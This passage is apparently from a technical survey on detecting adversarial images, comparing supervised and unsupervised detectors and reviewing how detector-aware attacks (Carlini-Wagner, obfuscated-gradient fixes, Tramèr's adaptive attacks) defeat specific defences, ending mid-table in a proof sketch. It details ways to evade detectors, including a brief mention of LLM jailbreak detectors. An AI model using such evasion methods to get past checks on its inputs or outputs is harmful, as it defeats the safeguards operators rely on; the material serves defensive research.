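A supervised detector can be much smaller than these. Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, trained a support vector machine on the classifier's ten output scores. Its abnormality score for a vector of class scores v has the form

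f(v) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−γ‖v − vᵢ‖²)

where the vᵢ are vectors from training images, the weight aᵢ is positive for attacked images and negative for clean ones, and γ determines how far the influence of each image extends. An input is suspicious if its class scores resemble those of attacked training images.

An earlier method by Kwon and colleagues used only the gap between the two highest class scores. The table compares the two methods' accuracy with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, when half the test images were clean.

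| Attacks in training and testing | Gap between the top two | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| BIM | 85.5% | 89.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner and BIM | 70.5% | 88.3% |

The gap detects Carlini-Wagner images about as well as all ten scores do, but it fails when the test includes both Carlini-Wagner and BIM images. This is probably because Carlini-Wagner images end up near a boundary, with an unusually small gap, while BIM images lie deep inside the wrong class, with an unusually large one. A single threshold can reject only one of these extremes, whereas the support vector machine can reject both. Even a threshold that caught every Carlini-Wagner image and rejected no clean ones would reach an accuracy of just 75% if it missed every BIM image.

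The machine achieved its best result, 98.7%, on BIM images made for a different network, VGG19. Those images had an average L2 perturbation of 9.0, compared with 0.23 for the ResNet18, so they should have been easy to recognise. Uelwer and colleagues always tested on the attacks they had trained on. Their results support training on a mixture if the operator expects that mixture, but don't show how well the machine would detect other attacks.

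The formula suggests that the detector could fail on inputs far from all the training examples. For these inputs, every exponential is close to zero, so f(v) is close to b. The detector therefore classifies them all the same way, and if b is below the threshold, it labels them clean. A distance score fitted to clean images instead flags any unfamiliar input as suspicious.

### Eight detectors on the same attacks

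In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors against attackers who did not know about them. For density with dropout and for LID, they trained a new detector for each attack and tested it on the same attack. A third supervised detector uses natural-scene statistics, the regularities in how neighbouring pixels vary. They trained it only on images attacked with L∞ PGD, at six strengths, and tested it on all the attacks.

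The other five detectors, which include the familiar feature squeezing and MagNet, learned from clean images. Deep neural rejection (DNR) trains support vector machines to classify images from the outputs of several late layers and rejects an input if no class gets a high probability. Neural-network invariant checking (NIC) models the normal outputs of each layer and the normal relation between neighbouring layers. SFAD, the reviewers' own method, combines measures of uncertainty with a check on whether the detector and the classifier agree.

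The table gives detection rates, with false positive rates in brackets. The MNIST column averages 19 attack settings.

| Detector | Attacks in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | same as in testing | 53.0% (2.3%) | 35.0% (7.3%) |
| LID | same as in testing | 76.1% (1.2%) | 53.0% (3.8%) |
| Natural-scene statistics | PGD only | 77.2% (0%) | 87.6% (6.6%) |
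| Feature squeezing | none | 94.6% (5.3%) | 29.3% (5.1%) |
| MagNet | none | 78.7% (0.2%) | 0.7% (0.8%) |
| DNR | none | 67.2% (10.0%) | 32.1% (10.0%) |
| SFAD | none | 90.0% (10.8%) | 67.9% (10.9%) |
| NIC | none | 99.8% (10.1%) | 43.6% (10.1%) |

Many of these comparisons are unfair because the false positive rates differ. The comparison between MagNet and LID on MNIST is still valid because MagNet caught more attacks while rejecting fewer clean images, even though LID had trained on each attack. On the CIFAR-10 images, the detector with natural-scene statistics caught far more FGSM attacks than LID, although it had trained on PGD and LID had trained on FGSM. Its false positive rate was higher, but the gap in detection is large enough to suggest that the choice of signal mattered more here than training on the right attack.

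The detector based on natural-scene statistics generalised less evenly than the averages suggest. On MNIST, it caught all PGD images of the kind it had trained on, all FGSM and BIM images, and 98.5% of DeepFool images. But it caught only 2.47% of images from the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.01% from JSMA, which changes few pixels and so leaves most local statistics as they were. For a high-confidence version of Carlini-Wagner, it caught 58.6% of images at a milder setting and 5.9% at a stronger one, whereas a detector that simply responded to larger perturbations would have caught more at the stronger setting. The detector is a support vector machine, so it may have accepted the stronger images because they were unlike anything in its training set.

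Aldahdooh and colleagues expect it to do very well once the designer adds other attacks to the training data. That may be optimistic, since training LID on five margins of the Carlini-Wagner attack did not help it in tests by Lu and colleagues.

A detector can fail even when it is trained on the attack it is tested against. On MNIST, the detector using density and dropout caught 73.9% of L2 PGD images at a budget of 1. At a budget of 1.5 it accepted almost everything, catching only 0.04% of the attacks with a false positive rate of zero. The training set counts noisy images as clean, so about two thirds of its examples are labelled clean. If the scores hardly separate the two groups, a logistic regression with a probability cutoff of one half can do best by never rejecting anything. Across the datasets, this detector's false positive rate ranged from 0% to 17.09%, depending on the attack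 used in training. A designer can avoid this by training the score on attacks but setting the threshold on clean images.

### The cost of giving up attack data

Goibert and colleagues built the same detectors with and without attacked images to measure the difference directly. Their own detector treats the classifier as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as edges. For a given input, an edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's learned weight times the activation of the neuron where it starts. The detector keeps only edges whose learned weights grew little during training, because the researchers suspected that attacks exploit these connections while clean inputs mostly use the well-trained ones.

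To compare graphs, the detector adds the edges from heaviest to lightest and records the weights at which each connected group appears and merges into an older one. Suppose a graph has the edges A–B with weight 9, C–D with weight 7 and B–C with weight 2. The group {A, B} appears at 9 and never merges into an older one. The group {C, D} appears at 7 and merges into {A, B} at 2. These pairs, (9, never) and (7, 2), form the graph's persistence diagram. If an attack raises the weight of B–C to 6, the second pair becomes (7, 6).

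A support vector machine learned to separate clean from attacked examples in the supervised setting, while a one-class version learned only the region that clean examples occupy in the unsupervised setting. The researchers also trained both versions on LID and Mahalanobis distances, instead of using the usual weighted sums. The table gives AUCs for a ResNet on SVHN, attacked by PGD at a budget of 0.01.

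| Detector | With attacked images | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 88.4% | 87.3% | 1.1 points |
| LID | 83.5% | 77.6% | 5.9 points |
| Mahalanobis | 77.2% | 71.2% | 6.0 points |

Training without examples of attacks lowers AUC moderately for LID and Mahalanobis. For persistence diagrams, the drop is too small to distinguish from random variation, since the 80% confidence interval around each AUC extends about 2.5 points either way. For LID and Mahalanobis, the intervals with and without attack examples also overlap slightly. All these figures come from one network and one attack.

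Goibert and colleagues argue that supervised results give a false sense of security because nobody can know in advance which algorithm an attacker will use. The table shows only part of that risk, because it compares a detector trained on the attack it is tested against with one trained without attacks. It doesn't include a detector trained on the wrong attack, which could do worse than the unsupervised one.

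### MEAD: every attack on an image must fail

Tests of unseen attacks usually report each attack separately, so a detector can miss different images each time and still get good figures throughout. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, proposed a stricter count. They attack each test image in many ways with the same distance measure and budget, discard the attempts that do not fool the classifier, and count the image as detected only if the detector rejects all the rest. This amounts to giving each image the lowest abnormality score among its successful attacked versions:

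s_MEAD(x) = minⱼ s(x′ⱼ)

Suppose four attacks fool the classifier on every image, and the detector catches 90% of the images altered by each attack. If it misses the same images for every attack, the MEAD detection rate is also 90%. If its misses are independent across attacks, the rate is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Besides familiar attacks, the pool includes versions that maximise unusual objectives. Let p be the class probabilities for the clean image, q those for the attacked one and y the true class. The objectives are

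- cross-entropy, −log q_y
- Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)
- Fisher-Rao distance, 2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))
- Gini impurity, 1 − √(Σ qᵢ²).

When the classifier is almost certain about the clean image, p_y is close to 1, so the divergence reduces to −log q_y and the Fisher-Rao distance to 2 arccos(√q_y). Both increase as the probability of the true class falls, as cross-entropy does. Gini impurity is highest when all the classes are equally likely, so maximizing it moves the image towards a decision boundary instead of deep into a wrong class.

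The CIFAR-10 results fit this analysis. The table gives average AUCs for PGD attacks limited in L1 distance. The three supervised detectors, listed first, were trained on L∞ PGD images at about 8/255.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback-Leibler | Fisher-Rao | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-scene statistics | 67.4% | 67.1% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| Density and dropout | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.8% | 74.3% |
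| LID | 69.6% | 69.4% | 69.1% | 88.9% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 73.5% |
| MagNet | 49.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 50.1% |

Feature squeezing loses almost 20 points against Gini attacks, although it was not trained on any attack that it could have specialised in. Its score measures how far the class probabilities move when a filter simplifies the image, and they tend to move less if they start closer together. With two classes, returning to 0.85 and 0.15 from 0.05 and 0.95 gives an L1 distance of 1.6, compared with 0.8 from 0.45 and 0.55. LID responds in the opposite way because it gives high scores to images between two groups.

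Combining the attacks can reveal a weakness that no single column shows. The density-and-dropout detector had an AUC of at least 69.8% for every objective, but only 50.9% when it had to catch all of them. The next table gives the AUCs under MEAD, averaged over four groups: attacks limited in L1, L2 and L∞ distance, and an attack that rotates and shifts the image without a distance limit.

| Detector | Attacks in training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
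|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-scene statistics | PGD | 71.8% | 90.7% |
| Density and dropout | PGD | 53.0% | 51.5% |
| LID | PGD | 64.0% | 85.4% |
| Feature squeezing | none | 66.4% | 72.8% |
| MagNet | none | 64.6% | 93.4% |

Training with examples of attacks doesn't consistently produce a better detector than training without them. A supervised detector ranks first on CIFAR-10 and an unsupervised one on MNIST, while density with dropout ranks last on both. Even the best CIFAR-10 detector would have to reject an average of 66.1% of clean images to catch 95% of attacked ones.

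MEAD results depend on the pool of attacks. For an image already in the test, adding another successful attack to the pool can turn a detection into a miss but never the reverse. The L∞ test is stricter because its group contains several kinds of attack at the same budget, while most of the L1 and L2 groups contain only PGD. Granese and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, so the figures are not a worst case in the security sense.

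### Betting on the attack

The argument for supervision is that real attacks leave particular traces, and a detector can learn from examples which traces matter. This works well if the operator can predict the attack, for instance because most attackers use the same published software. Supervision improved LID and Mahalanobis by about six points in the SVHN experiment. What a detector learns can also carry over to related attacks, as it did for the detector that uses natural-scene statistics.

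The argument against training on examples of attacks is that the attacker chooses an attack after the detector is finished. If the detector catches only 0.01% of JSMA images, an attacker can get past it by switching from PGD to JSMA, without knowing anything about the detector. Covering each new attack also requires generating new examples and retraining, which Aldahdooh and colleagues consider inappropriate for very complex detectors.

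Training a detector on a mixture of attacks makes it less reliant on any single one, but this has a drawback. Granese and colleagues illustrated this using two overlapping clouds of points, a small classifier, and a support vector machine as the detector.

| Attacks in training | Accuracy on cross-entropy attacks | Accuracy on Gini attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71% | 62% |
| Gini | 63% | 87% |
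| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

The mixture did better than training on the wrong attack but worse than training on the right one. With only 180 test points, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Training an unsupervised detector doesn't require choosing an attack, but its score will still detect some attacks better than others. MagNet's AUC of about 50% in the L1 group is no better than guessing, and feature squeezing is weak against Gini attacks because of the formula for its score. The designer of an unsupervised detector might not notice such a weakness without testing it on many kinds of attack. Attacked images are therefore useful for testing a detector even if it is trained only on clean images, as long as the designer doesn't also use them to tune it.

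### GraphRectify: moving a detector to another network

A detector that uses a classifier's internal layers normally has to be retrained when the operator replaces the classifier. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to reuse most of the detector. Their supervised detector converts the output of each of four classifier stages into a vector of 128 numbers, using a small projection for each stage. It then compares the four vectors and computes a score from their relations.

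For a new classifier, the method keeps the part that compares the vectors and trains only new projections and four small correction networks. If v_new is a stage's vector from the new classifier and v_old the vector for the same image from the old one, the corrected vector is

v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

where R is the correction network. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, each of the 128 numbers can change by at most 0.1. This training still requires attacked images, made by running PGD on the new classifier.

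Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved detectors between two ResNets and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a different type of network. They compared each moved detector with one of the same design trained from scratch on the new classifier. The table gives average AUCs under four detector-aware attacks, by the share of the training data available for the new classifier.

| Share of data | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, moved | STL-10, from scratch | STL-10, moved | SVHN, from scratch | SVHN, moved |
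|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.7% | 82.6% | 72.7% | 56.4% | 77.1% | 90.3% |
| 5% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 83.8% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 82.1% | 81.9% | 83.0% | 94.7% |
| 25% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 82.4% | 86.9% | 83.4% | 94.3% |
| 100% | 88.8% | 93.2% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 82.1% | 95.4% |

With the smallest share of the data, 1% (420 images for CIFAR-10), training from scratch worked better than moving the detector on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On STL-10, a collection of photographs with far fewer labelled images, moving the detector was better only with 25% of the data or more. On SVHN, it was better at every share tested.

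The corrections seem to account for the gain. The average AUC over all tests was 87.7% for the full method, 84.0% for training from scratch, and 81.9% without the corrections or with zeros in place of the old classifier's vectors. Reusing the old detector without any new training gave 29.9%. An AUC that far below 50% means the detector usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones, which would be expected if the attack easily lowered a score that no longer fitted the classifier.

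The attacks may not have been as strong as possible, because they always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The method also blocks gradients from passing through the old classifier's vectors. If this block stayed in place during the attacks, they could not account for how changing the image would affect those vectors, which would have given the full method an advantage over the versions without the vectors.

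The moved detector also needs the old classifier for every new image, because the corrections use that classifier's vectors. An operator who replaces a network to save computation would have to keep running both networks.

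## When the attacker knows the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks aimed at the classifier alone, so they measure only how a detector scores the images those attacks produce. An attacker who knows the detector can choose any image within the perturbation budget, and can succeed if the classifier gets at least one of those images wrong and the detector accepts it.

### One accepted image is enough

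For a clean image x with true class y, three sets define the problem.

- B(x) contains every valid image within distance ε of x.
- M contains every image that the classifier assigns to a class other than y.
- A contains every image that the detector accepts, meaning s(x′) < τ.

The detector fails on x if at least one image belongs to all three:

B(x) ∩ M ∩ A ≠ ∅

The detector fails if the lowest abnormality score among the misclassified images in B(x) is below τ. MEAD takes this minimum over a list of known attacks instead of the whole budget.

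Suppose a detector rejects inputs with an abnormality score above 6. An attack that targets only the classifier alters a photograph of a truck so that the classifier labels it "frog", but the altered image scores 9. The detector rejects it, and the evaluator counts this as a success for the detector. If the classifier also labels another altered version within the same perturbation budget "frog", and that version scores 4, the detector accepts it and so still fails on this photograph.

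Calibration can't rule out that second image. A 5% false positive rate means that A contains about 95% of clean photographs, but almost all images in B(x) are ones no camera would produce. Lowering the average score of clean photographs doesn't help either, because it doesn't determine how the detector scores the rest of B(x). At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so B(x) contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them were both misclassified and accepted, there would still be about 10²⁷⁸⁰ such images. Random sampling would almost never find one, but a gradient-based search might.

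A successful search proves that the detector fails on x, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none can. A detection rate measured under a detector-aware attack is therefore an upper limit on the rate against the best possible attack.

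### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors with their own L2 attack, which doesn't limit how much an image can change, so they judged a detector mainly by how much more the attack had to change an image to evade it. On an unprotected digit classifier, the attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 2.05.

Carlini and Wagner first tested ten detectors against attackers who didn't know about the detector, and six did much worse than their designers had believed. Metzen's side network caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, with a false positive rate of 28%. Another detector, which rejected an image if it failed any of a series of tests on the network's inner layers, rejected 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

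Grosse's detector, which adds a class for adversarial inputs to the classifier, initially did much better on handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the attacks, and the classifier labelled half of the rest correctly. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network. Their attack succeeded on every digit without being detected, and the average change to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%. An attacker can steer an image away from the adversarial class as easily as from the true class, because both are outputs of the same network.

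The table gives the results for all ten. Percentages are detection rates.

| Detector | Detector-unaware attack | Average L2 change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST 98.5%; CIFAR-10 70%, with 40% false positives | MNIST 2.26, up from 2.05 |
| Separate network on the image | MNIST 98%; CIFAR-10 as above | MNIST 2.31, up from 2.05 |
| Side network on an inner layer | CIFAR-10 81%, with 28% false positives | CIFAR-10 0.227, up from 0.169 |
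| Last principal components of the image | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | evaded, no figure given |
| Classifier restricted to the first principal components | not reported | less than for an ordinary convolutional network |
| Series of tests on inner layers | first test: MNIST 62%, with 37% false positives; CIFAR-10 56%, with 40% | no separate test |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | fails on both | no separate test |
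| Kernel density | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST 3.81, up from 2.05 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST 75%; CIFAR-10 95% | MNIST 3.68, up from 2.05; CIFAR-10 1.1, about five times as much |
| Blurring the image | 80% of minimal attacks stop working | no increase |

The attacker had to make changes 34% larger to fool the side network, the biggest increase among the three detectors that use a trained network. But an L2 change of 0.227 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about one brightness step out of 255 per value, which is too small to see. Carlini and Wagner concluded that detectors based on a second network were the least effective, because whatever lets an attacker fool one network also works against two.

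### Kernel density and dropout

Kernel density and dropout, the two scores from Feinman and colleagues, were the hardest to evade. To evade the density score on MNIST, the attacker had to move an image far enough into the wrong class's group for its density to look normal. This nearly doubled the average change, to 3.81, a size at which people begin to notice something wrong with the digit. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the density score works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found similar classifiers effective at protecting MNIST.

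On CIFAR-10, attackers didn't need to adapt their attack to evade the density score, because the ordinary attack usually raised an image's density. Judged on MNIST alone, the score would have seemed the best of the ten detectors.

Dropout uncertainty worked better on photographs, where it caught 95% of detector-unaware attacks. It still caught 60% of the images from the first detector-aware attack. Carlini and Wagner found that this attack's objective combined quantities of very different sizes, so gradient descent made little progress. They replaced it with an objective that pushed many randomly thinned copies of the network towards the same wrong label, and the new attack succeeded on 98% of images.

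They considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took an average L2 change of 1.1, which was still invisible to a person but more than twice the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench now uses. An attacker held to that limit might have failed on many images.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Designers can easily stop testing their own detectors too early, as the first attack on dropout shows. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as secure against fully informed attackers. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or misleading, so gradient-based attacks had no useful direction to follow. The researchers call this effect obfuscated gradients. With better attacks, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

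Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was among the seven. Ma and colleagues had tested it with an attack that included the LID score in its objective, and the attack succeeded on no images. But the attack could change an image by any amount, so it could have replaced a truck with a real photograph of a frog, which the detector would normally accept. The search must therefore have gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the gradient, which treats an image's current nearest neighbours as fixed. Changing the image changes which neighbours are nearest, so the gradient points in the wrong direction.

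They then showed that the attacker didn't need that gradient. High-confidence attacks on the classifier alone, with an L∞ budget of 0.015 (about 4/255), reduced its accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of these images, compared with 98% of clean ones. Lu and colleagues had found the same weakness with larger margins, although their detection rates fell less.

Athalye and colleagues list other signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons:

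- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them
- random changes find adversarial images where gradient descent finds none
- a much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

### Detectors already tested by their designers

Almost no papers proposing defences by 2017 tested them against attacks designed to defeat them, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defences from three major conferences, most of which had already been tested this way, and reduced the performance of every one below its reported results. Five of the thirteen involve detecting or rejecting inputs.

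Roth and colleagues reported that their noise test still caught 71.4% of attacks that took the noise into account. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the test's score rises when a wrong answer is either unusually fragile or unusually confident. Minimal attacks produce fragile answers, and PGD produces overconfident ones. The attack Roth and colleagues had tried addressed the fragility but not the excess confidence. When Tramèr and colleagues searched for images whose logits resembled those of a clean image from another class, detection fell to 17% with one kind of noise. With ten kinds it fell to 10%, because each of the ten tests had to be looser to keep false positives down. When the search also included the noise, the detection rate was 0%, lower than the false positive rate, and the classifier got every image wrong.

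The detector by Yu and colleagues accepts an image only if it is stable under noise and easy to attack again. In their own tests, it caught at least 49% of detector-aware attacks on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues found that images with both properties often exist between an original and a confidently misclassified version of it. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of their attacks on either dataset.

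The original test combined four goals in one objective, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one of them dominated the rest. The code also left out a standard part of PGD that keeps the steps the same size, so the attack hardly moved the input when the classifier was confident. The detector uses the same code to count PGD steps, so fixing the code might have improved the detector.

One detector for speech recognition compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the beginning of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three attacks, and some recordings failed to get past the detector even with no limit on the distortion. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded on every recording, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for the same system without the detector.

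Another defence pairs a generative classifier with a detector that rejects images whose class probabilities form an unusual pattern. The detector caught only 10% of CIFAR-10 attacks aimed at the classifier alone, and none of those that gave an image the internal features of a different class. On MNIST, the classifier was so random that it mislabelled an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could have resubmitted the same digit until the classifier got it wrong.

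The fifth detector kept some of its robustness. It has one network per class, each trained to give high scores to clean images of its own class and low scores to attacked images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses the class and that class's network decides whether to accept the input. In the other, the class networks make both decisions. The designers tested the detector with an attack that tried to raise the scores of several wrong classes at once, which weakened it because only the predicted class's score matters. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the most successful attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second.

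More steps and restarts lowered these figures by only one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought a better attack was unlikely to reduce them much further. This detector was also the only one of the five whose networks had been trained against worst-case images. However, 37% is lower than the accuracy of a classifier with ordinary adversarial training and no detector.

Twelve of the thirteen groups of designers replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single attack would have defeated every defence, and that nobody can fully automate such tests.

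### Simple scores under direct attack in 2026

In a preprint from November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simple detectors, each through its own score. One used the softmax score and another used energy. The third used a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which scales each value by its spread but ignores correlations between values. The fourth was a logistic regression on the network's internal activations. The researchers used PGD at 8/255 to push images towards preset wrong classes, kept 1,000 successful attacks per test, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The table gives the CIFAR-10 averages for these detectors and for the verifier that the paper proposes.

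| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Activations | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Verifier | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The bypass rate here is the share of successful attacks that the detector accepts. Since at least 96.4% of attacks fooled the classifier, the share of all attacks that both fool the classifier and get past the detector would be only slightly lower.

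An AUC of 2.7% means that the clean photograph gets the higher abnormality score in 97.3% of pairs of one clean and one attacked image. Some clean photographs are blurred, badly lit or hard to classify, and nobody has adjusted them to get a low score. The attack, however, keeps lowering its image's score even after it falls below the threshold. With the softmax score, the classifier therefore gives the attacked image a wrong label with more confidence than it has in most of its correct labels.

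Reversing the rule, so that the detector rejects inputs with low scores, would catch these images. But an attacker who knew about the change could stop at an ordinary score instead. The AUC might then be around 50%, and most attacks would still get through. The bypass rate is therefore more informative than the AUC when the attacker is aiming at a threshold. On STL-10, the activation detector had an AUC of 37%, much higher than on CIFAR-10, yet it accepted every attacked image.

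The failure of the Mahalanobis distance is consistent with *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, which reports that heavily altered images could evade the same kind of score even though many looked like coloured noise.

### A verifier trained against attacks on itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. If the classifier predicts class t, and v_t(x) is the probability that the verifier gives that class, the abnormality score is

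s(x) = 1 − v_t(x)

For example, the classifier might label a clean image of a truck "truck", and the verifier might give that label a probability of 0.9. The score is then 0.1. If an attack makes the classifier answer "frog" but the verifier gives "frog" a probability of only 0.05, the score is 0.95. To evade detection, the attacker also has to make the verifier give "frog" a high probability.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, a seven-step PGD attack changes images by up to 8/255 to make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class, make the verifier miss the true label, and make the classifier's internal activations resemble those of clean images from the wrong class. The verifier then learns to give the altered images their original labels while keeping its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's.

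Removing the adversarial part of the training lowered the verifier's AUC under detector-aware PGD from 81.7% to 1.0% and raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table, which are averages over three seeds.) Without that training, the verifier's AUC is no better than those of the four simple scores, probably because the verifier remains so similar to the classifier that an image that fools one also fools the other.

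Imitating the wrong class's activations, the most distinctive part of the method, didn't improve detection. A verifier trained without it had a higher AUC on CIFAR-10 (83.2%) and a lower bypass rate (51.1%). The imitation mainly helped the verifier label clean images correctly. Without it, the method is close to ordinary adversarial training of a second network, so the verifier's strengths and weaknesses should resemble those of adversarially trained classifiers.

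One of those weaknesses is that protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. An L2 attack of up to 3.0 had a bypass rate of 95.6% on CIFAR-10, and the detector caught 2.7% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, fewer than random rejection would. The verifier had trained only on changes of up to 8/255 per value, which on CIFAR-10 give an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so the attack could make larger L2 changes than any in its training. On STL-10, the bypass rate was only 37.6%. The original STL-10 photographs have 96 × 96 pixels, and changing every value by 8/255 at that size gives an L2 distance of about 5.2. If the researchers kept that size, the attack's limit of 3.0 was well below the largest L2 changes the verifier had trained on.

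The results under L∞ attacks may also be too favourable. Detector-aware PGD and two attacks not used in training gave AUCs between 79.1% and 79.2% on CIFAR-10, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far take as a sign that the verifier generalises. But both of the other attacks are close relatives of PGD, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that such attacks tend to succeed or fail together. The attacks also aimed for one preset wrong class per image, although a real attacker might accept any of the nine. Trying every class exposed the weakness of the detector with one network per class.

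The paper is a preprint, and its authors chose and ran the baselines themselves. They compared the verifier with four simple scores and with versions of itself, but not with an earlier detector trained against worst-case attacks. The large gap in the table therefore shows that adversarial training helps, but not that this verifier uses it better than other detectors do. Independent researchers would need to design their own attack on the verifier to learn whether its true bypass rate is close to 57%.

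### Attackers who know less

Detector designers often reply that many real attackers know less than this. Someone who runs a standard downloaded attack on a public classifier may never learn which detector the company uses. Some recent work on language models makes the limitation explicit. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors only on published jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse). *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) claims to detect new unsafe inputs, but doesn't claim to detect inputs optimised against its detector.

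This claim is reasonable if the detector does well under those conditions, but several detectors don't. LID accepted 97% of high-confidence images from attackers who ignored it. Most of the ten detectors from 2017 also did poorly against an attack that was not designed to evade them.

Carlini and Wagner also ran the limited-knowledge attack, which relies on a substitute, against the detectors that passed this first test. For Grosse's detector, they gave the attacker and the defender half of the digits each. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as against an unprotected network, and the average L2 change rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

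Keeping the parameters secret also did little to protect the other detectors. Against kernel density on MNIST, an attacker who knew the classifier estimated densities from 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, and succeeded with no increase in distortion. Against Metzen's side network, an attacker who knew the classifier targeted a substitute detector, and 84% of the attacks also evaded the defender's. When the changes were 28% larger, 98% did. Against dropout, the attacker didn't have the defender's classifier either, only a network trained on a different part of the data, but 90% of the attacks still worked against the defender's network, and 98% did when the changes were 15% larger.

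Hiding the classifier can increase an attack's distortion much more than Grosse's detector did. On unprotected digit classifiers, the average change was 2.05 when the attacker had the network and 5.1 when the attacker had to use a substitute. Tramèr and colleagues caution that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because two networks with the same design can still differ greatly inside. The 98% success rates come from simple digits, closely matched substitutes and an attack with no fixed limit on distortion, so they may overstate the danger to a private classifier when attackers can make only small changes.

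A detector is harder to keep secret if the attacker can query the system, because each acceptance or rejection reveals something about the threshold. Athalye and colleagues argue that a realistic test should at least let the attacker know the design and training method and submit queries. One possible response is to watch for suspicious sequences of queries. Lee and colleagues built a detector that does this, and they report that an existing attack designed to evade such systems got past theirs only by adding a lot of noise. They argue that any other attack would have to do the same, but they have shown this only for existing attacks, and nobody has yet published one designed specifically for their detector.

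## What detection can achieve in principle

The attacks described so far defeated detectors one at a time, so a better design might still work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that any detector that withstands all attacks within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands all attacks within ε/2 and never rejects anything. Researchers have tried for years to build such classifiers, with limited success, so a very strong detector would be surprising.

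### Robust risk with and without rejection

Let f be a classifier and x a clean image with true label y. The robust risk is the share of images for which an attacker can cause an error:

R(ε) = P[ some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y ]

The image x is itself within ε of x, so the risk includes mistakes on clean images. If the system may also reject inputs, rejecting an altered image counts as a success, but rejecting the clean one counts as an error. The robust risk with detection is

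R_det(ε) = P[ f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ∉ {y, reject} ]

Suppose a system mislabels six of 100 clean photographs and rejects another five, and an attacker can get a wrong label accepted for 29 of the others. These 40 failures make the robust risk with detection 40%, and its complement, the robust accuracy with detection, is 60%. A detector that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but a robust accuracy with detection of zero.

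### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ in up to three steps.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

For example, suppose an attacker can change only one pixel in a photograph of a truck. The pixel's value is 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 8.

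| Pixel value | Detector's answer |
|---|---|
| 97 to 103 | truck |
| 92 to 96 and 104 to 108 | reject |
| 109 and above | frog |

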